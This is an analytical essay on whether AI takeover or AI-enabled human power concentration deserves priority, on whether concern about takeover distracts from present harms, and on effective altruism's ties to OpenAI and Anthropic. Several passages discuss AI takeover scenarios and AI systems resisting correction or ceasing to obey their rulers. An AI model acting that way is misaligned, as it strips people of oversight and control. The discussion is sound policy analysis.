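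She also concedes that preventing extinction may not lock anything in. If humanity survives this decade but dies out a few decades later, the long-term benefit is lost too, so her argument needs the time of perils hypothesis. As Ben Millwood pointed out in the comments, people who believe that hypothesis often expect settling space to make humanity safe, because no single disaster could reach everyone. But if spreading through space protects the species, it might protect its institutions and ideologies in the same way, although someone could still think that survival is easier to secure than a constitution.

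MacAskill replied that AI takeover mostly isn't about extinction. Sustaining present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so if even a small fraction of AI systems cared slightly about keeping some people alive, whether from nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise, they could do it with almost none of their resources. Even if humanity died out, he argued, the AI would still spread to the stars. He gave a less than 1% chance that anything by 2100 would permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though somewhat lower if the effect also has to be predictable.

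Those two percentages leave out how large the effects are. A 50% chance of changing the value of the future by 2% matters only as much as a 1% chance of losing everything. MacAskill clearly thinks the typical change would be much larger than 2%, and he may be right. But the comparison depends on that judgement, and on whether anyone can push the change in a good direction.

His reply is also a weaker argument for prioritising power concentration than it might seem. If civilisation usually survives an AI takeover under new rulers, the takeover belongs in the same category as human tyranny, and Hutchinson can no longer put AI takeover first on the ground that extinction is uniquely permanent. But the reply does not show that a human ruler would be worse or more likely than an AI one, so it remains open which danger should come first.

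Whether AI takeover would be worse than human takeover depends partly on what the human rulers would be like. People willing to seize power are probably worse than average, and power may corrupt the rest. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Even well-meaning rulers might make their moral blind spots permanent, as the Victorians or the Romans would have done with theirs. On the other hand, a perfectly secure dictator would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, and in a very rich world he could make everyone comfortable at little cost to himself. A human ruler would also share some of our values and could enjoy life, which an AI might be unable to do. Davidson has argued that human takeover might still be worse, and Hadshar doesn't find it obvious that either is much worse.

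MacAskill also reported a poll he had run at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. It asked people to imagine a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas for that person by priority. The combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
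5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The welfare and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other)
9. The governance of space

Only 16 people responded, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of people at the summit. A few different respondents might have changed the order of the top two. The question was also about where one more talented person should go, so a respondent could believe that AI takeover is several times more dangerous and still send that person to power concentration, which has far fewer people and much less money. The poll is decent evidence that some people close to the field now take power concentration very seriously, but weak evidence of what effective altruists in general believe.

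### Policies that serve both aims, and policies that divide them

Ranking the two dangers matters less where the same work reduces both. Many proposed safeguards would reduce both, because a goal that an AI system acquired by accident can look much the same from outside as one that somebody planted in it.

| Measure | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on human power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Can reveal goals that a system picked up in training | Can reveal loyalties that somebody gave it |
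| Transparency about capabilities and their use | Exposes dangerous systems earlier | Exposes people who are using AI to gain power |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff report unsafe development | Makes it harder for executives to conspire |
| Security inside AI companies | Makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with training | The same, though it also slows the spread of AI to others |
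| One central AI project | May reduce racing | Puts far more power in one place |
| Wide access to the best AI | Helps society defend itself, but spreads dangerous abilities | Narrows the gap between the powerful and everyone else |

A pause in AI development would probably also help with both, as Hutchinson notes, by giving the world more time to prepare. How much it helped would depend largely on who enforced it and whether they paused their own development too.

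The aims of preventing AI takeover and preventing concentration of power conflict most over whether to centralise AI development in a single project. Competition is a major reason to expect companies to neglect safety, so someone worried mainly about takeover might want a government to merge all the leading companies. Hadshar and Davidson weighed up this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). One project would have fewer places for spies to attack and would end the race between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. They pointed out that a larger American lead might let the United States slow down but might also prompt China to speed up. They found the overall effect very unclear and guessed that centralising was probably harmful because of the power it would concentrate.

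Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to centralise AI development in a single project, because they disagree about how much of the future's value a dictatorship would destroy. As an invented example, suppose a single project would cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If a takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a dictatorship would destroy half, centralising saves 2% of that value in expectation and loses 1.5%, so it is slightly worth doing. If a dictatorship would destroy 90%, centralising loses 2.7% and is a mistake. The gain and loss are equal if a dictatorship would destroy two thirds.

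The danger from centralising also depends on how quickly AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. If the explosion is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. The project might hand power back, for example by giving the model to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. If progress were slower, rivals and legislators would have time to respond.

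An international project might reduce racing without giving one government all the power. Forethought has examined several forms it could take, including a UN-led project and a US-led coalition. One model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to jointly run communications satellites. Under this model, AGI would be shared commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific project. The United States and its partners would have to accept an arrangement in which it had more control than they did, but less than it could have alone.

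If everyone can use the most capable AI, no small group has a great advantage, but terrorists can use it too, perhaps to design biological weapons. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This seems a sensible compromise, but someone has to decide what is safe, and an AI company that wanted to keep its best systems to itself could claim that sharing them was too dangerous.

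Some measures only move power from one group to another. Government oversight makes it harder for the head of an AI company to seize control, but could make it easier for officials. Contracts between companies and governments can limit this risk by making sure neither side has too much influence. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States would spread power further, but it would also increase the number of governments that might join an AI race.

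### Would solving alignment help a dictator?

Lucas Tucker, a self-described newcomer to the forum, replied to MacAskill's comment that AI safety is about who should guide the future by asking whether safety was then more about empowering the right people than about aligning any technology. The question is fair because a would-be dictator needs AI that does what he intends. If AI systems were unreliable, he would have to worry that his army might turn on him, and 80,000 Hours lists this fear among the reasons power might stay distributed.

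A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and no human dares to use AI to seize power. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses obedient AI to establish a permanent tyranny. The risk of AI takeover is then 10% (0.2 × 0.5) and the risk of tyranny 8% (0.8 × 0.1). Now suppose research raises the chance of success to 90%. The risk of takeover falls from 10% to 5%, and the risk of tyranny rises from 8% to 9%.

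On these figures, alignment research is still clearly worth doing, but it loses a fifth of its benefit if the two outcomes are equally bad. It would lose all of its benefit only if obedient AI led to tyranny half the time. The model probably overstates the problem, because unreliable AI may not deter ambitious people, who might wrongly believe they had solved alignment.

Preventing human power grabs may be one way to prevent AI takeover. One commenter under Hutchinson's post suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to the AI that kept him in power, which would make a later AI takeover easier. A ruler who has replaced his officials and soldiers with AI has also removed the people most likely to notice that it has stopped obeying him.

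The conflict also depends on what researchers align AI with. A system could follow its user's instructions in ordinary matters but refuse to help anyone break the law or seize power. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, has since proposed designing AI agents to obey human laws. Hadshar considers this one of the more promising research agendas. Such agents would be more useful against an illegal coup than against a ruler who can change the law before he acts. The safeguard would also fail if the people in charge of training secretly removed it, so it works best alongside outside audits.

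Some people would go further and give AI systems good values of their own, so that the systems would resist a tyrant whatever the law said. But this requires machines that sometimes refuse to obey people, which alignment researchers have been trying to avoid. If developers got the values slightly wrong, the systems might also resist being corrected.

### Reasons not to work on it

Some effective altruists accept that concentrated power would be terrible but doubt that anyone should work on preventing it, partly because it might lower other risks. A world with a single AI developer would have no race, and a world with a single government would have no wars between great powers. But the struggle to become the only developer or government could be more dangerous than ordinary competition, since the losers would expect to lose everything. Regulation, treaties and technical progress might also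 reduce these risks without putting one group in charge.

Work on the problem could also backfire. It could give ambitious people ideas, or prompt a leader who thinks his rivals are planning a power grab to try to act first. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends less confrontational language ("power concentration" instead of "power grabs") and work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules. The change of wording seems unlikely to fool powerful people. Choosing work that is hard to misuse is a better answer, because a company can open its models to auditors without anyone having to publish details of how a coup might work.

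The hardest objection to answer is that the problem may be impossible to solve. If an intelligence explosion gives one company overwhelming capabilities, everyone else may have to rely on its goodwill. The people with the most to gain from concentrating power already have a lot of it, and can lobby against safeguards now or remove them later. Hadshar replies that nearly everyone would benefit from preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are already powerful, because only a few of them could end up with that power and the rest would lose what they have.

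This shared interest may not be enough, because each powerful person might hope to be among the winners or fear that holding back would only help a rival. Safeguards have a better chance if governments and companies agree on them while nobody knows who will be ahead. Safeguards that require the consent of several independent bodies, for instance, would also be difficult for one leader to remove.

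Hadshar doesn't claim that the measures proposed so far would solve the whole problem, and says hardly anyone has tried to find out what works. That makes it hard to defend a very large budget for preventing power concentration now. But most of the cheaper measures, such as audits and whistleblower protection, would be worth funding even if they only helped prevent an AI takeover, so the case for starting with them doesn't depend on which danger is greater.

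## Whether concern about takeover takes attention from other harms

Audits and whistleblower protection may help against both AI takeover and human power grabs, but someone still has to pay for them and get them through a legislature. Critics often make the distraction claim, which is that worry about takeover uses up the public concern, money and political time needed to address AI's other harms.

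The complaint that concern about AI takeover takes attention from other harms became prominent in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that over 30,000 people signed it, and that researchers who study the harms AI already causes objected to the attention it gave to speculative risks. In June Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that an "adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. The same month, the journal Nature ran an editorial which concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big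 bang, low bar*). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more philosophical version of the claim. They accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but think this breaks down once someone multiplies a small chance of extinction by endless future generations, because no violation of a living person's rights can then compare. This is a reasonable worry about strong longtermists, but it applies much less to people who fear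 takeover for the sake of those alive today, or who expect diminishing returns and so want to spread their money over several problems. It also concerns what a theory recommends, which may differ from the effects its supporters have had.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Her remark and Whittaker's contain three separately testable claims: that the public worries less about other harms, that funders give less to work on them, and that legislators do less about them.

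### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

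The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their P values for the number of tests. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

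| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
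| The same | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only the first is statistically clear. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The distraction claim predicts such a fall, but it did not reappear in the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a very small distraction, a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, remains possible.

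The experiments are good evidence that warning people about extinction doesn't make them less concerned about bias or job loss, at least in the short term. But participants saw only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and the headlines shifted fear of a catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which risks to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention inside institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion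 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In 2024, study participants thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Fear of existential harm is now common too. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Neither poll can show whether this fear has replaced concern about present harms, since someone who wants AI to slow down may be worried about extinction, their job or their child's use of chatbots. A pollster would have to ask about both kinds of harm repeatedly and find that concern about present harms fell as concern about existential ones rose.

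What people did online in 2023 provides some indirect evidence. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side of the debate, collected five kinds of evidence that year, which Swoboda and colleagues later relied on. Two concern attention. Prominent critics of present-day AI, including Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's surge in existential-risk coverage than before it. Google searches also rose for most of the critics, organisations and harms that Grunewald checked.

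He then estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, allowing for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a decrease of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with a margin of error that just excluded zero. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false, so they are weak evidence either way.

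### What would count as displacement

Searching takes almost no effort, so searches are weak evidence about how limited resources are used. Showing that work on takeover has displaced other work requires a fixed budget and good evidence of what it would otherwise have funded.

Suppose a foundation spends a fixed $100 million a year on AI and moves $20 million of it into alignment. If $15 million of that would otherwise have gone to labour research and $5 million to AI in medicine, then three quarters of the new alignment money came from labour research. If instead a new donor who fears takeover gives the foundation the $20 million, and would not otherwise have given it away, labour research loses no money, even though its share of the foundation's spending falls.

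A large gap between two funding totals, such as those for alignment and for work on power concentration, therefore doesn't show that one area took money from the other. Growth in spending on present harms doesn't show that concern about takeover diverted nothing from them, since that spending may have risen every year and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had worried about takeover.

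Environmental policy, another of Grunewald's strands, shows how difficult the second condition is to test. The same emissions often cause both climate change and air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, doesn't think that climate change, the more speculative danger, drew attention away from air pollution, the present one. He argues that rich countries turned to climate change after getting their air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about theirs. The share of deaths due to air pollution has also fallen over the past three decades, though not in the poorer countries. But nobody can observe whether it would have fallen faster without climate change on the agenda.

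### Money

Funders kept supporting work on present harms after existential risk from AI became widely known. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, and the foundations behind Humanity AI have since pledged $500 million.

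Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the ones from August 2023 may partly reflect earlier priorities. The grants still make it hard to believe the most alarming version of the claim, that funding for work on other harms will disappear. It was also never obvious how alignment would take money from the Ford Foundation, since Ford and Coefficient Giving have separate budgets and the people in charge of them want different things.

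Displacement is much easier to find inside effective altruism. 80,000 Hours has a limited number of staff, and what they worked on before it turned towards AI is on record. That turn took attention away from malaria, farm animals and the climate, not from the other harms of AI. Blake Richards and colleagues had raised a similar concern in the magazine Noema in 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so making extinction from AI a global priority could draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

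Work on the other harms of AI is most likely to be short of people. Coefficient Giving has too few staff, so the time they spend on alignment grants leaves less for labour grants. Graduates who make a career of alignment research likewise can't spend it on other harms. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that people worried about existential risk have been better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Little is known about what those students would otherwise have done. Some might have studied algorithmic bias or unemployment, but many people with the skills for alignment research could have gone to a software company instead, in which case recruiting them took no one away from work on the other harms.

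### Laws and bills

Events in 2023 and 2024 give little support to the claim that concern about takeover distracts from other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of publicity about extinction, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Swoboda and colleagues point out that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

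The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so some of those three could have gone to the subjects crowded into the fourth. The organisers answered that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those other harms, which is a decent answer if they then do so.

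Loi and colleagues are more concerned with who sets the agenda. They note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's discussions on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of access to lawmakers, but to show that the fellowship drew attention away from other harms, we would also need to know which subjects the senators would have taken up without the fellow.

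By late 2026, American politicians were paying far more attention to advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

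None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would replace lost wages, tax AI's profits or change who owns them. The SAFE AI Act might help workers indirectly, because the government could require human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow, which would give people longer to adapt. Its effect on power concentration is mixed. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, but the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency power to halt models, which may trouble people who worry about government overreach.

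The origins of the FRONTIER Act look more like displacement. It began in June 2026 as a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft covered topics including workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. DLA Piper's *US Federal* gives the draft's length as 269 pages and lists a separate title on the workforce. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the draft's sponsors introduced only the part on oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, about seven weeks later, leaving out the workforce provisions.

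Fear of catastrophe may not be what pushed workers out of the bill. A narrow bill is usually easier to pass than a broad one, and the House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed the full draft within hours. Workforce development also tends to mean training, which would do little for people if machines could do nearly every job. It is also far from clear that Congress would have passed the workforce title by itself. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

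Congress has a fixed amount of floor time, as the distraction claim requires, but many other subjects compete for it. In the week that Hashim and colleagues compared the bills, members of both houses were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China. Without the AI safety bills, Congress might well have held more hearings like those and still done nothing about unemployment.

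A federal law could take protection away from people much more directly by overriding state laws. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress passed rules on catastrophic risk and, as part of the same deal, cancelled state laws on biased hiring software, the public would clearly lose an existing protection. All three current proposals avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

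Groups that worry about takeover have helped defend those state laws. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits. The letter also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A consumer group would be unlikely to sign if it thought the cause was a distraction. But the letter puts standards for advanced AI first, describing them as the necessary foundation, and lists further protection for children who use chatbots among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

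Other politicians have tried to cover both kinds of harm. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented six principles for addressing "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career campaigning on wages and inequality, now wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders is unlikely to have forgotten about workers, but working on a ban leaves him less time to work on a minimum wage.

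### The argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

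Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the dangers. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it suspended Gemini's image generator for producing historically inaccurate and biased pictures. For the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's decisions and Biden's order as evidence that politicians had not stopped paying attention to present harms.

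Their reply to the fourth effect has become much less convincing. Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, so politicians are clearly putting a lot of effort into dangers from more advanced systems. One reason is the fear of losing control, and another is the summer's incidents, which are no longer hypothetical. This part of the first premise looks considerably stronger than it did in 2024, so the dispute now depends more on the second.

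Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about takeover might consider this useless. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the argument's conclusion is false. Talk of existential risk could distract people in ways the four effects leave out, such as by influencing which careers graduates choose. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether its campaigns distract anyone.

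Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI hype who co-writes AI Snake Oil, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that concern about takeover would distract from other harms. He considered separately its effects on individual opinion and on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that the feared distraction had happened in neither case. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics had benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

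Grunewald eventually decided that the question was unimportant. He argued that people who agreed on how large the risks were would also agree on whether existential risk was a distraction, so they should debate the risks instead. Bristow and colleagues likewise attribute much of the dispute to different estimates of the chance that AI escapes control. Grunewald is right about critics who think that chance is negligible, since for them any time spent on it is wasted. But he dismisses the question too quickly for everyone else. Two people who both put the risk of takeover at 5% still need to know whether a campaign against it will prevent the passage of a law that would help workers. Loi and colleagues also object to weighing rights against probabilities at all, and agreeing on the numbers would not resolve that objection.

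### Whether the worries help each other

Present harms may make an existential catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the chance of a catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push countries to build and use worse weapons.

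They suggest that AI already acts as a risk factor by changing who has power over whom. Countries that fear falling behind in AI may cut corners on safety, cooperate less and invest in autonomous weapons. Large technology companies can be hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance also helps states learn more about their citizens and control them more. None of this requires AI as capable as a human. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy and countries then fail to coordinate against existential threats.

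Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much risk these factors add. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI arms race raises the chance of a great-power war by one percentage point, and that such a war has a 1% chance of leading to human extinction. The race then adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. A direct 5% risk of extinction would imply 500 times as many, so someone who already gives takeover a high probability will still want to put most of the effort into preventing it.

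The idea also gives much more weight to some present harms than to others. It gives longtermists a reason to care about surveillance, arms races and companies that governments can't control, which all bear on the concentration of power. It gives them far less reason to care about a biased credit score or a translator who has lost her job, unless enough such cases cause political unrest. Critics who care about these harms for the sake of the people who suffer them will not be satisfied by an argument that ranks harms by how much they add to existential risk.

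The two sides can cooperate on policy without agreeing about any of this. Bristow and colleagues find that both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same rules. An independent auditor with access to a model can test it for hidden goals and for discrimination. But the auditor's time is also limited, and a law that requires only tests for catastrophic risk will not fund tests for other harms.

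## Effective altruism's ties to AI companies

Employees of Anthropic may soon be among the main donors to groups that check whether AI companies, including Anthropic, are safe. Effective altruists have had close ties to such companies for almost a decade, and critics say the movement helped build the companies' power and now overlooks it. Grant pages, funding announcements and a stock market filing establish most of the facts.

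### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the partnership mattered more than the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its directors in early 2018.

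Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations trying to build transformative AI, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, and Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would also make safety a more respectable subject elsewhere. It was right that OpenAI would become important, but it is harder to judge whether the board seat gave Open Philanthropy much influence.

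Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this. But it also called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us" on the same page, and a reader can't tell how much of that judgement came from friendship.

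Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a leading AI safety funder.

OpenAI had started in 2015 and had other large donors, so the grant didn't create it. Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion was over thirty times the $30 million grant. The grant may have let OpenAI run some experiments sooner, but Hoffman's point about approval seems more important. A researcher who worried about AI could feel better about joining OpenAI once Open Philanthropy had a director there.

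### Anthropic's founders and first investors

The ties to Anthropic are closer. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it with several colleagues in early 2021. Anthropic (2021) announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first funding round, of $124 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz had also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million when Anthropic had around 40 staff. He was then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's main donors, and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

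According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), these two rounds raised $704 million, about half a per cent of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. The rounds mattered more than that percentage suggests, because a research company with 40 employees has fewer investors to choose from than one with billions in revenue. Some of the early investors, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, did not obviously need effective altruism to interest them in AI. But the movement's donors clearly did more to get Anthropic started than Open Philanthropy did for OpenAI.

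Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the links since then in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. Ben Mann, another Anthropic founder, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei has publicly pledged to give at least 10% of his income to effective charities. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. But nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

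According to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This addresses the suspicion that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves, but some conflict of interest remains because the nonprofit can give away more if the share price rises.

### The stock market listing

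Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the donations that could follow. The table values all of them at $83 a share.

| Source of donations | Approximate value | What could delay or prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has announced no timetable |
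| Shares that employees have pledged | $20 billion | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Shares with which Anthropic matches those pledges | $46 billion | Donors may leave them in charitable accounts that have no deadline for spending |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | The pledges aren't binding, and founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

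Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. If it were a tenth of the employees' pledges and the matching shares, spread over ten years, AI safety would receive $660 million a year. That is about a third of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving is on track to give to all causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

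Some of the money may go to problems that critics call neglected. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including to address AI's effects on workers. It has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, at least six times the $10–30 million that Coefficient Giving offered in its call for work on AI and global health. A company that automates work may therefore become one of the larger funders of research on how automation affects workers, which is generous but not ideal.

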